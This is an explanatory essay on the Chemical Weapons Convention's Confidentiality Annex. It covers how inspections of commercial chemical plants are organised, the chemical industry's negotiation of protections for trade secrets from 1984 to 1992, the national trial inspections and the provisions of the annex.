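# The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex and the inspection of chemical companies

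## What the Convention asks of chemical companies and what they wanted to keep secret

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and obliges its members to destroy any they have. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 member countries, which the treaty calls States Parties. Earlier arms control treaties had affected little of private industry, mostly nuclear facilities and a few missile factories. Under the Convention, international inspectors routinely visit ordinary commercial chemical plants. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how information from those visits and from companies' own reports is protected.

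The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Convention. All States Parties belong to its Conference, a rotating group of them sits on its Executive Council, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors. The treaty binds governments, not companies, so each State Party must pass laws requiring its companies to comply. Each must also set up a National Authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW, collects the companies' data and escorts inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Information About the Convention* that the treaty has 24 articles and three annexes: one lists chemicals, one (by far the longest) sets out verification procedures, and the third is the Confidentiality Annex.

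Much of the OPCW's early work was watching governments destroy their chemical weapons. That job is largely over. Eight countries had declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Most inspections are now at industrial sites, which accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections that the OPCW (2025) counted for 2024.

### Why the ban reaches ordinary factories

Thiodiglycol is a sulfur-containing solvent. Textile printers dissolve dyes in it, according to the chemical database Haz-Map, and manufacturers use it in ballpoint pen ink. It is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent better known as mustard gas, which can be made from it in a single reaction step.

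The Office of Technology Assessment studied what the treaty would mean for industry for the US Congress. Its report, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), noted that nearly all the chemicals used to make warfare agents, like thiodiglycol, have legitimate commercial uses, in products such as pesticides, drugs, plastics and paints. A nuclear weapons programme needs a large and specialised industrial base, but a chemical weapons programme can use equipment that any country can buy, and satellite images are a poor way to tell whether a plant is making weapons or commercial products. A treaty that covered only arsenals and military factories would therefore let a government destroy its mustard gas but keep the means of making more in its ink industry.

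The negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than banning thiodiglycol, which would have been expensive for pen makers. Article II, which India's National Authority quotes in *Fundamental Provisions*, counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a use that the treaty allows, and the type and quantity fit that use. The treaty permits industrial, agricultural, medical and research uses, as well as work on protection against chemical weapons. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives States Parties the right to use toxic chemicals for these purposes and, in return, requires them to open those chemicals to verification.

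The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, so the definition covers agents nobody has invented yet. It also makes inspection difficult, because the same drum of thiodiglycol is either a legal product or a chemical weapon depending on what its owner means to do with it. Inspectors have to infer that intention from how much a plant makes, what its equipment can do, where the product goes and whether its records match what is in its tanks. Companies keep much of this information from one another.

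### The schedules and the quantities that matter

Nobody could inspect every use of every toxic chemical, so the Convention names the chemicals and families of chemicals that need monitoring. It sorts them into three lists, called schedules, by the danger they pose and how much ordinary commerce depends on them.

Schedule 1 covers warfare agents, such as sulfur mustard and the nerve agents sarin and VX, and their closest precursors. These chemicals have little or no civilian use, and a State Party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Some do have peaceful uses. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* mentions cancer drugs and the shellfish poison saxitoxin, which laboratories use to calibrate seafood tests. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use that are either precursors or possible weapons. One is thiodiglycol, a precursor of sulfur mustard, and the OPCW's *Guide to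 Schedules* (2018) uses this pair to illustrate how the schedules relate. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in very large volumes. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both used as poison gases in the First World War, are now raw materials for plastics, and triethanolamine, a precursor of nitrogen mustard, is an ingredient in shampoo.

The Convention also covers "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted "discrete organic chemicals", roughly any distinct carbon compound apart from simple ones such as carbon dioxide. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. The concern is the equipment, since a versatile plant that makes a harmless compound might soon be used to make a harmful one. Stricter rules apply where the product contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the elements used to make most chemical warfare agents.

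Most categories have two thresholds. A company must report to its National Authority above the lower one, and inspectors may visit above the higher one. The figures below are annual and, except for those for Schedule 1, come from the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex.

| Category | Example | Declaration required | Open to routine inspection |
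|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sulfur mustard, sarin | Above 100 grams for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; all facilities producing for protective purposes | Every declared production facility |
| Schedule 2A, starred | BZ, a hallucinogen | Above 1 kilogram | Above 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2A, other | Amiton, a pesticide | Above 100 kilograms | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
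| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial compounds | Above 200 tonnes in total | Above 200 tonnes in total |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Some pesticides | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |

*Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the UK government's notes for companies that handle these chemicals, still lists the same Schedule 2 declaration figures.

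A company's obligations depend on what it does with a chemical as well as on the quantity. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, only production counts, so a shampoo factory does not have to declare the triethanolamine it buys. For Schedule 2, the rules also cover companies that process or consume the chemical. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), the negotiators' text, defines processing as a physical operation, such as formulation, that leaves the chemical unchanged. Consumption means converting it into another chemical by a reaction. An ink maker that buys 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and blends it into ink is therefore processing a Schedule 2 chemical, and inspectors from The Hague may visit. Mixtures that contain only a little of the chemical are generally exempt, so a company that fills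 pens with the ink should not be covered. The rules also apply to firms that would not expect to be involved in arms control. The Office of Technology Assessment's list of downstream users included carmakers, electronics companies, paper mills and mines.

### Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections

A declaration is a written report that the company sends to its National Authority, which forwards it to the OPCW. For a Schedule 2 site, it gives the owner and address, the main activities of each relevant plant, and the plant's production capacity for each declared chemical. It also gives the total amount of each chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, how much it expects to handle in the coming year and when, and the purpose, including the types of product and the countries that received exports.

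Companies would have preferred to report all quantities in broad ranges, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows this for the less dangerous categories. A Schedule 3 producer need only report a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and similar ranges apply to unlisted chemicals. On request, the Technical Secretariat sends other States Parties a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their owners and chemicals, but the treaty excludes capacities, tonnages and purposes from that list.

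A routine inspection checks a site's declaration and does not imply suspicion. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present, that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to a forbidden use. The Technical Secretariat picks these sites partly by the risk they pose. It picks Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities by a weighted random draw. The yearly cap on visits to these two groups in any one country is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites in them, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can thus expect at most eight visits a year, and one with 1,000 at most 20, so most of these plants will not be inspected in a given year.

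Checking for diversion is essentially bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, makes 100 tonnes, sells 80 and sends 1 tonne to waste. Its tanks should then hold 24 tonnes. If they hold 14, the inspectors will want to know where the other 10 went. For this calculation, which chemists call a mass balance, they need production logs, stock counts, waste records and sales invoices. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies awaiting a visit, advises them to have all of these ready, along with process diagrams and lists of products. It adds that inspectors typically ask to see control rooms, laboratories, pilot plants, warehouses and even first aid rooms, where they note the medicines in stock, presumably because a plant that handled nerve agents would keep antidotes.

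Any State Party that suspects another of violating the Convention may request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW can inspect any place on the other's territory, declared or not, at very short notice. According to the UK guide, no State Party has ever requested one. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected challenge inspections to be rare at declared chemical plants, reasoning that a government would not waste one on a site that inspectors could visit anyway. For chemical companies, the Convention has so far meant paperwork and occasional routine visits, and the visits were the main reason for concern about secrets.

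### What a company stands to lose

Confidential business information means trade secrets and other commercial data whose disclosure would harm a company. In a chemical plant, it includes the temperatures and pressures of a process, the order in which ingredients enter the reactor, the catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction or steers it towards the wanted product) and the yield (the share of raw material that ends up as product). It also includes costs, customers, suppliers, production capacity and plans for products not yet on the market.

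Companies often cannot patent what they want to protect, because a small improvement to a known process may not be new enough. Where they can, a patent requires them to publish the details, and US companies complained in the early 1990s that some countries did little to stop copying. So they relied on secrecy. The law protects a trade secret against theft, but not against a rival who works it out independently. A company may learn of a theft only when a cheaper version of its product appears, and it would then have to prove that someone had stolen the information. Even if it won in court, its competitors would still know the secret.

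The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that developing and testing a new pesticide took about ten years and $25 million. Companies also had reason to fear theft of their secrets. In a 1992 survey that the Office cited, eight of eleven US chemical companies reported attempts to take proprietary information. They estimated losses for six incidents, which totaled $86.25 million. The survey is weak evidence of how common such theft was, because only 246 of the 5,000 companies approached across all industries replied, and victims were probably more likely to reply than others. But it does show that thieves wanted customer lists, prices and process information, all of which an inspector might come across.

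A glance at a dial could reveal a valuable trade secret. Two companies might make the same bulk chemical by the same well-known reaction. After years of trials, one of them has discovered that running the reactor 15 degrees cooler than usual, with a slightly different catalyst, raises the yield from 90 to 94 per cent. If the plant takes in enough raw material each year to make 50,000 tonnes at a perfect yield, the improvement adds 2,000 tonnes of product a year. The temperature is shown on a panel in the control room. An inspector who reads it learns nothing about chemical weapons, but a rival who heard the number could skip a good part of the trials.

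Chemical traces can also reveal trade secrets. Inspectors may have samples taken from a valve or seal to test for undeclared agents, and the residue can contain other chemicals that have passed through the same pipes. In a plant that makes many products on shared equipment, these might include a pesticide the company has not yet announced. A by-product could even indicate which synthesis route its chemists chose.

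Monsanto, a US agricultural chemicals company, hosted a test of how much an inspector could learn during a trial inspection of its plant at Luling, Louisiana. One member of the team was a Monsanto engineer who did not know the site and was told to collect as much useful commercial information as he could. He learned enough about the process from looking around and reading plant records to save a competitor significant development time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, and it probably was, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy with no inspection duties and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team.

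The Office concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the danger. A spy would have to join the OPCW, get onto the team for the right plant and know what to look for there, and bribing an employee would be easier. This argument seems persuasive about deliberate espionage but is less reassuring about carelessness, since inspectors who visit many plants will talk to one another about what they have seen and can let a secret out unintentionally. A large producer may survive losing the secret of one process, but a small firm that depends on a single speciality might not.

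Some of what companies guard has no bearing on compliance. Inspectors do not need a catalyst's recipe to conclude that a plant is not making sarin, so the company can reasonably withhold it. Sales records and capacities are harder to withhold, because without them inspectors cannot tell whether ten tonnes of thiodiglycol went to an ink maker or to a weapons programme. The company has to show these to inspectors it did not choose, some from countries where its competitors are based, and then trust the OPCW to protect what they record. If missing records or denied access prevent inspectors from reaching a conclusion, they may report an "uncertainty". The UK guide warns companies that this suggests to every other State Party that the country is in breach. Inspectors must therefore see enough to judge compliance, but no more, at sites as different as a phosgene works and an ink factory.

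## How the chemical industry came to support inspections, 1984 to 1992

Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing a ban on chemical weapons since 1968, and verification was one of their main disagreements. Western governments wanted international inspectors on site, while the Soviet Union and its allies thought each country could largely check itself. In April 1984 the United States proposed a draft treaty allowing challenge inspections anywhere, within 48 hours and with no right of refusal.

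The demand "truly shocked the international community", according to a study from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Until then, governments had monitored arms control treaties from a distance, with satellites and spies. The Soviet Union rejected the American draft. Its objections, according to Bernauer's guide to the talks for the United Nations, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), were that the inspections would be too intrusive and would affect peaceful economic activity. Western chemical companies could also have raised these objections.

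Western companies took little interest at this stage. Bernauer dates their involvement to 1986 and 1987, when a treaty suddenly looked possible. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union had begun to accept one kind of inspection after another, and in August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to short-notice inspections without a right of refusal. On 12 October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 per cent of US chemicals, announced that it supported the treaty. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, still described the working draft as based on the American proposal of 1984.

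### Why companies wanted a treaty

The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. Iraq had used poison gas in its war with Iran, and some of the materials had come from European suppliers. In December 1988 the West German government reported to its parliament on an investigation of five firms accused of illegally selling Iraq chemicals and equipment for making weapons, according to the chronology in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (1989), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists Fund. On 1 January 1989 the *New York Times*, citing unnamed US officials, named another West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, as a central designer of a suspected poison gas factory at Rabta in Libya. The affair strained relations between the United States and West Germany, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl ordered a commission to study tighter export laws.

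Most chemical companies had no part in any of this, but they faced the consequences. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the peace research group GRIP (1991) held a conference on the subject and concluded from the Rabta affair that governments needed to control exports of both raw materials and production plants. Many already did. The Australia Group, a club of Western governments that coordinated such controls, had 19 members at the end of 1988. All had agreed to control exports of nine chemicals, including thiodiglycol, and they kept a warning list of 35 more.

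These controls were uneven. The Group had no charter and worked by consensus, and each member wrote its own rules. The United States controlled more than 40 chemicals. Bernauer found that members differed over which substances and technologies to control, how to treat re-exports and how committed they were. An exporter in a strict country could therefore lose a sale to a rival in a lax one, and it had no assurance that the list would stop growing. A treaty offered one set of rules for everyone and a possible end to the controls, since ministers presented them as a stopgap. In July 1989 the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain and other producers had imposed the controls "pending the achievement of a comprehensive ban" (Hansard, 1989).

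Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, made the commercial case to the industry in his *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons* (1989). He argued that a treaty with credible verification would let companies trade freely, and that without one, legitimate businesses were more likely to face suspicion and discrimination. Hawke was trying to win the industry's support, and it is hard to know how much each motive mattered to companies. But the industry's own joint statement of 1989 also asked for a treaty that protected the "free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals". Companies that hoped the treaty would replace export controls were disappointed. The Australia Group, which coordinates such controls, continued for decades after the negotiations, and Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* marks its recent anniversary.

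### What the associations asked for

The Chemical Manufacturers Association attached conditions to its support. It urged the US government to press for protection of confidential business information during inspections. It also opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian production and said that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. The claim about routine inspections was probably true, but it was also a convenient argument against paying for more of them. CEFIC, the federation of European chemical associations, issued its own statement in December 1987, and the Japan Chemical Industry Association took a similar position.

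Diplomats knew little about how chemical plants kept their records, and most of the associations also volunteered advice on data reporting, inspection protocols and the future Technical Secretariat. Industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989. In 1989 they and their Australian colleagues spent five days in Geneva, meeting partly among themselves and partly with the negotiators. Bernauer thought the talks could also help governments by removing opposition before the treaty reached national parliaments.

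By 1991 the requests had become more specific. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991), a paper for an Italian foreign affairs institute, reported strong industry support for facility agreements, then called facility attachments. These would set out in advance how inspectors would treat a particular site and its secrets. The drawback was the cost of negotiating so many of them. Sweden proposed dropping them and covering more plants instead, and pointed out that this would help confidentiality because the Technical Secretariat would no longer need to store detailed information about each site.

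The associations and most Western governments disagreed about how many plants to open to inspection. The draft focused on a few factories, and many delegations worried that a cheat would use another one. West Germany suggested a register of all chemical works, with spot checks on those that inspectors did not visit regularly. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, a *New York Times* report (Lewis, 1989), cited diplomats who said this could mean several thousand inspections a year. Britain proposed instead letting each country request a limited number of inspections at any plant in another country. CEFIC wanted any such additional visits limited to checking that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to reduce the loss of secrets. Greco reported that most Western governments thought this too narrow. He added that a random draw would suit companies better than quotas for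 each country, because a company picked at random is not being accused of anything.

The final text of 1992 gave the industry a good part of what it had asked for:

| What the associations sought | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Protection of confidential business information | A separate Confidentiality Annex |
| Facility agreements | The norm for Schedule 2 sites; for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, only if the government asks |
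| No expansion of routine checks | Inspections extend to Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, with a yearly cap for each country |
| Additional visits only to look for Schedule 1 chemicals | Inspectors check the declaration as well, but the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals is a particular aim |

The third row was the main defeat, though the cap made it much easier to bear.

### The Canberra conference of 1989

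The largest meeting between the two sides was first planned as a conference on the trade in chemicals and equipment that could be used for weapons. US Secretary of State James Baker announced in March 1989 that Australia would host it. Many developing countries suspected that the conference was an attempt to spread export controls. Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, Ahmad Kamal, wrote in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* that they feared a ban would be misused to deny them ordinary chemical technology. To avoid a boycott, the organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty. Even so, the Group of 21, a bloc of neutral and non-aligned countries, warned a month before the meeting that it must not become an alternative to the Geneva talks.

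The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, chaired by Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Bernauer counted 66 states in attendance, but Libya and Syria did not attend. The industry delegates represented 95 per cent of the world's chemical production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, and delegates from Iran and Iraq were among those who joined the industry statement.

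In the seven-point statement, the companies expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and said they would work with governments towards a global ban. They called for the destruction of all stockpiles and weapons factories, and promised to continue the dialogue until the treaty was in force. They also announced a permanent industry forum in Geneva to advise the negotiators, open to companies from developing and industrialised countries. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said the global industry had never before made a joint statement on anything. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had spent months drafting the statement. Delegates from developing countries were the last to agree because they feared for their countries' economic growth.

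Associations from seven countries, including the United States, West Germany and Japan, said they had set up or would soon set up self-policing systems. The American programme was to cover 175 firms, which would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive exports, check that orders had a peaceful purpose and report suspicious ones to the government.

All of this was voluntary. The companies had endorsed the treaty before diplomats settled its inspection rules, so they could still argue over every detail of access to their plants. The *Los Angeles Times* still had reason to call the agreement a milestone, because the major producers had previously been divided over inspections. A government that wanted to resist the treaty could no longer easily claim that its chemical industry would not accept it.

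### Rehearsals in working plants

Negotiators and companies also needed to know whether inspections could work. In June 1986, Australia reported on a trial at a chemical plant, according to a catalogue from CBW Events. In 1988 the negotiators asked all interested governments to run national trial inspections, and by December of that year 14 delegations had held one or were preparing to. The Soviet Union held its trial that month at the Sintez works in Dzerzhinsk. In the United States, government officials spent three days in February 1989 at a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, which made chemicals that the treaty would cover. Its owner, a subsidiary of the Dutch company Akzo, had volunteered.

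West Germany chose a difficult case, a plant inside a large chemical complex that made about 30 products on shared equipment. Five inspectors, all government experts, visited it on 9 February 1989. One of the products was a Schedule 2 chemical used in drugs, pigments and resins. The plant produced roughly 100 tonnes of it a year in a few short runs, but the equipment could have made ten times as much, so the inspectors had to establish that it had not.

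The inspectors had agreed the rules with the managers during a visit two weeks earlier. According to the West German report, which the Conference on Disarmament (1989) published, the parties divided the sensitive information into two groups. The inspectors could read papers on quantities, which then stayed locked up at the plant. They could not see the temperature, pressure, additives or reaction time. The managers covered those entries when the inspectors read the plant's operating diary, and they covered the names of customers and suppliers on the sales and purchase records. The inspectors saw only which countries the product had gone to.

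Despite these gaps, the inspectors could work out a mass balance from the plant's papers and published conversion factors. They also pooled samples from several points and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds, all typical of warfare agents. The managers had said that the legitimate process involved none of these, so the inspectors could interpret a negative result without knowing the recipe. The tests found no Schedule 1 chemicals, and the quantities matched the declaration.

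The French trial in March 1989 added a deliberate attempt to deceive the inspectors. The plant made no Schedule 2 chemicals, so the organisers treated one of its products as if it were on the list. The managers secretly diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a substance formed while making the final product. The three inspectors found the discrepancy in the accounts, and the managers explained it as an undeclared sale.

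France also went further in controlling what the inspectors could carry away. The plant gave them notebooks with numbered pages for their notes and collected the notebooks every evening. Someone from the plant checked any communication with the outside world, and four monitors watched the inspectors for excessive curiosity. At the end, the papers went into a special box that stayed on site. The French report recommended a container that neither side could open alone.

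The main burden was staff time. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors put in the equivalent of three months of a manager's work, and the French paper said that companies should not have to bear this expense. The plant's laboratory could not fit the analyses into its schedule, so the inspectors settled for air samples and had them analysed elsewhere after the visit. For real inspections, the paper called for results within 24 hours from the plant's own laboratory, which would also keep samples from leaving the site.

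Both trials were easier than a real inspection would be. The managers knew the dates and had agreed the procedure beforehand, and in France the inspection and monitoring teams included an engineer from the company that owned the plant. According to the French account, a company with a second set of books might have escaped detection, and the trial did not test for secret production elsewhere on the same site. When customers' names are covered, inspectors may learn which country a chemical went to, but the authorities there have to find out who bought it.

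Neither government measured how much the inspectors could have learned by looking around. Monsanto's trial at Luling suggests they could have learned a good deal. The European trials show that inspectors can check quantities without seeing reaction conditions or customers' names, but they provide much less evidence that an observant inspector will not notice other things.

The UN's *National trial inspections*, a chairman's summary of the first trials, appeared in June 1989, but governments kept running more. East Germany rehearsed a challenge inspection at a chemical plant in 1990 and favoured a stepwise procedure, in which inspectors would demand closer access only if the previous step had not settled the matter. Britain tried random selective access, in which inspectors see a sample of buildings or rooms rather than everything, at four military sites. Greco reported Britain's conclusion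 that this worked even at sites that stored nuclear weapons. This was encouraging for chemical companies, since few chemical plants have more sensitive information to protect than a nuclear weapons store.

### What earlier treaties offered

Greco also looked for precedents. The closest was the nuclear safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors, like those of the future OPCW, worked for an international body and visited commercial plants. Agency staff may not disclose industrial secrets. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the Agency keeps the information it holds on each facility to a minimum, examines especially sensitive material on the country's premises and lets the government escort inspectors. A government can also reject a particular inspector.

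Greco found few allegations of misconduct by Agency staff, and none of much significance, which was reassuring for companies. But he thought the comparison had limits. Safeguards dealt with three elements (plutonium, uranium and thorium), whose radioactivity makes them easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would have to deal with a great many compounds and bring a wide range of instruments, so they would have more chances to see things they did not need. Greco also feared that excessive secrecy could weaken confidence in a treaty, since by 1991 the Agency's critics were complaining of too little information rather than too many leaks.

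The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, was the first disarmament treaty with routine on-site inspections. Hosts could examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything unsuitable. They could keep an object covered if they showed that it was not a banned missile, for example by letting inspectors measure or weigh it. Much of this could work in a chemical plant. The secrecy rule was less suitable, because INF inspectors needed permission only from their own government to disclose what they had learned. The two superpowers could accept this because they inspected each other and each could retaliate, which a chemical company could not do.

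The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, let host countries refuse inspectors access to "sensitive points" and to containers less than two metres across in any dimension. Chemical negotiators could not use size as a test, because a container too small for a tank can still hold a dangerous quantity of nerve agent. The talks on that treaty also showed how much governments cared about equal treatment. France and Britain rejected inspections of arms factories because their own plants would have been inspected while those in North America and beyond the Urals were exempt. A worldwide chemical treaty largely avoided this problem.

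In March 1989, the month of its first trial inspection, France proposed that the chemical treaty should have an annex on confidentiality. The other negotiators agreed, but Greco found the 1991 draft fragmentary. Governments and the head of the Technical Secretariat could designate information as confidential, but the companies that owned it had no stated role. The draft contained almost nothing on how National Authorities should protect the information they received, and its section on leaks did not distinguish between kinds of breach. Companies therefore still could not know how well their information would be protected, four years after the American association had asked for protection.

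Governments had meanwhile grown more protective of their own secrets. Greco saw a tendency within the US administration to question inspections with no right of refusal, a principle it had itself proposed in 1984, out of concern for sensitive military sites. This concern helped the companies, because managed access, which the negotiators developed largely to protect military bases, could also protect commercial secrets such as a catalyst.

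### The doubters and the bargain

The big associations represented most of the industry's output but not most of its companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association later had 193 members, and the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Even if the treaty affected every member, more than nine in ten of the affected companies were outside the association that had negotiated on the industry's behalf.

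Small companies had good reasons to hesitate. Three months of a manager's time, a nuisance for a multinational, is a serious loss for a firm with only a few managers. The West German report treated the plant's books as reliable because a large company keeps so many interlocking records that it would struggle to falsify them all, but it warned that this reasoning did not apply to smaller firms. Inspectors might therefore need to look more closely at small firms, even though these had the fewest managers to spare.

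For drug makers, which often make many compounds on the same equipment, the greater risk was that a sample would reveal an unannounced product. By the US Senate's ratification debate in 1997, the trade associations for small speciality manufacturers, pharmaceutical companies and biotechnology firms all supported the treaty. They may not have been comfortable with it in 1989, when mainly the large producers spoke publicly for the industry.

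Those producers probably needed little persuading to support the ban itself, since it cost them no legitimate sales. They seem to have accepted inspections because they expected them to happen anyway, and to have decided that it was better to help write the rules. The American association declared its support only after the Soviet Union had removed the main obstacle to a treaty, and Bernauer called the industry's decision "a hard choice". Akzo then offered its plant for a trial and the companies set up a forum in Geneva, though they didn't have to do either.

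That gave them considerable influence. In May 1992, with the treaty almost finished, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard four witnesses on the remaining issues (*Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues*, 1992). They were the American negotiator, a Harvard biochemist, the head of a research centre, and Will Carpenter, a Monsanto vice president who chaired the Chemical Manufacturers Association's working group on chemical weapons.

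## The Confidentiality Annex of 1992

The negotiators completed the treaty text later in 1992, and it included the annex that France had proposed three years earlier. The annex has 23 paragraphs in four parts, covering general principles (1 to 4), staff (5 to 12), conduct at the inspected site (13 to 17) and leaks (18 to 23). It has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, as the US government noted in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, written before the treaty took effect.

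The annex builds on a general duty in Article VIII, paragraph 5, to inspect "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still lets the OPCW do its job on time. The OPCW must also request only the information it needs and take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military sites. Many of the annex's own protections likewise apply only as far as effective verification allows.

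### Asking for less

Paragraph 1 limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs to carry out its responsibilities efficiently and on time, because the OPCW cannot leak information it never collects. According to the US analysis, this means the OPCW may not request, collect or keep anything else. The paragraph also requires the OPCW to specify as precisely as possible, in its agreements and regulations, what a State Party has to show. This helps companies prepare, since a manager who knows beforehand that inspectors will want stock records but not reaction temperatures can put the temperature records away.

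The minimum varies with the type of site. The Convention gives inspectors access to records at a Schedule 2 site, as appropriate, to check that nobody has diverted the chemical. At a Schedule 3 site or a plant making unlisted chemicals, inspectors see records only if they and the government agree that this would help. For example, an ink maker using thiodiglycol (Schedule 2) may have to show its sales ledger, while access to such a ledger at a phosgene works (Schedule 3) is open to negotiation.

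### What is confidential, and who may still see it

Under paragraph 2(a), information is confidential if the State Party that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. The State Party does not have to give a reason. Information is also confidential if the Director-General judges that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that State Party or the working of the treaty. This second rule protects a company whose government forgot to mark a document. A unit of the Technical Secretariat must check all incoming data for confidential material.

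The annex contains no general definition of a secret. Greco had noticed this in the 1991 draft and thought the double test essential because it covered both the country's interests and the treaty's. Companies are mentioned in neither test, only in the Policy on Confidentiality, the detailed rules that the OPCW (2017) last revised 20 years after adopting them. When deciding whether something is confidential, the Director-General must weigh possible harm to a company, and any advantage that disclosure might give to another, against the needs of verification and the benefit of releasing general information about how the treaty is working.

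The OPCW may not publish or release anything it obtains in carrying out the Convention, confidential or not, except in three cases set out in paragraph 2(c):

- It may release general information about the treaty's implementation if the Conference or the Executive Council so decides.
- It may release any information with the express consent of the State Party concerned.
- It may release classified information through procedures that the Conference has approved, and only as the Convention requires.

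The annex left the classification levels for later. Greco had suggested writing them into it, as an extra guarantee for governments.

The storage rules resemble the French trial of 1989, in which the inspectors' papers stayed at the plant in a special box. Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one site may stay locked up there, and inspectors must take away as little confidential information as they can. Staff in The Hague see this information only if they need it for their work. The Technical Secretariat must also store information, as far as effective verification allows, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. It could, for example, file a report under a code number and keep the list of codes elsewhere. This is useful against a casual reader but probably less so against an expert, who can identify the plant from the chemical's name if the country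 has only one large producer of it.

Other governments must still receive enough data to be assured of everyone's compliance. Under paragraph 2(b), the Technical Secretariat routinely gives them the initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty entitles them to. The wording does not make clear how much of a company's declaration this includes. The sentence on declarations refers to the Verification Annex, under which the site lists sent to governments on request omit tonnages and capacities. But under the OPCW's Policy, the organization must share any data that paragraph 2(b) requires it to, even data with the highest classification.

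A company's figures may therefore reach officials in countries where its competitors are based. Those officials must protect the data according to its level of confidentiality (paragraph 4) and, under Article VII, may use it only for purposes of the Convention. If asked, their government must explain how it handles the data. This is one of the weaker points in the protection of company data, because the annex gives the OPCW no right to check the explanation on site.

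### Rules for the staff

Every job in the Technical Secretariat has a written description that specifies which confidential information, if any, its holder may see. Managers must consider an employee's record on confidentiality in performance reviews and remind staff of the penalties for leaks. Paragraph 7 bars all staff, including the Director-General, from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave the Secretariat.

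Each employee also signs an individual secrecy agreement, which covers the period of employment and the five years after it (paragraph 9). The ban on disclosure itself has no time limit. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that the negotiators expected the information to be worth much less to outsiders after five years. That is plausible for sales plans but less so for a process that a plant may run for decades. After the five years, a former inspector still has a duty of secrecy, but the OPCW no longer has a signed agreement to invoke and cannot dismiss someone who has already left.

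The Technical Secretariat must also notify a country at least 30 days before a staff member receives clearance for confidential information about activities there (paragraph 11). For inspectors, the notice that the OPCW proposes to designate them meets this requirement. Under the general inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, and can object to one later. But once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot remove an inspector from the team for that inspection.

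A government has less power over headquarters staff than over inspectors. According to the US analysis, a government has no explicit right to stop an employee from seeing information about it. It could therefore keep an inspector out of its factories but might not be entitled to stop the same person from reading about them in The Hague.

Negotiators of a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to close both gaps. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces their draft confidentiality rules. Under these rules, secrecy agreements would have had no time limit, and a government could have refused a staff member's clearance within the 30 days. Governments never adopted the protocol, so the rules remain untried.

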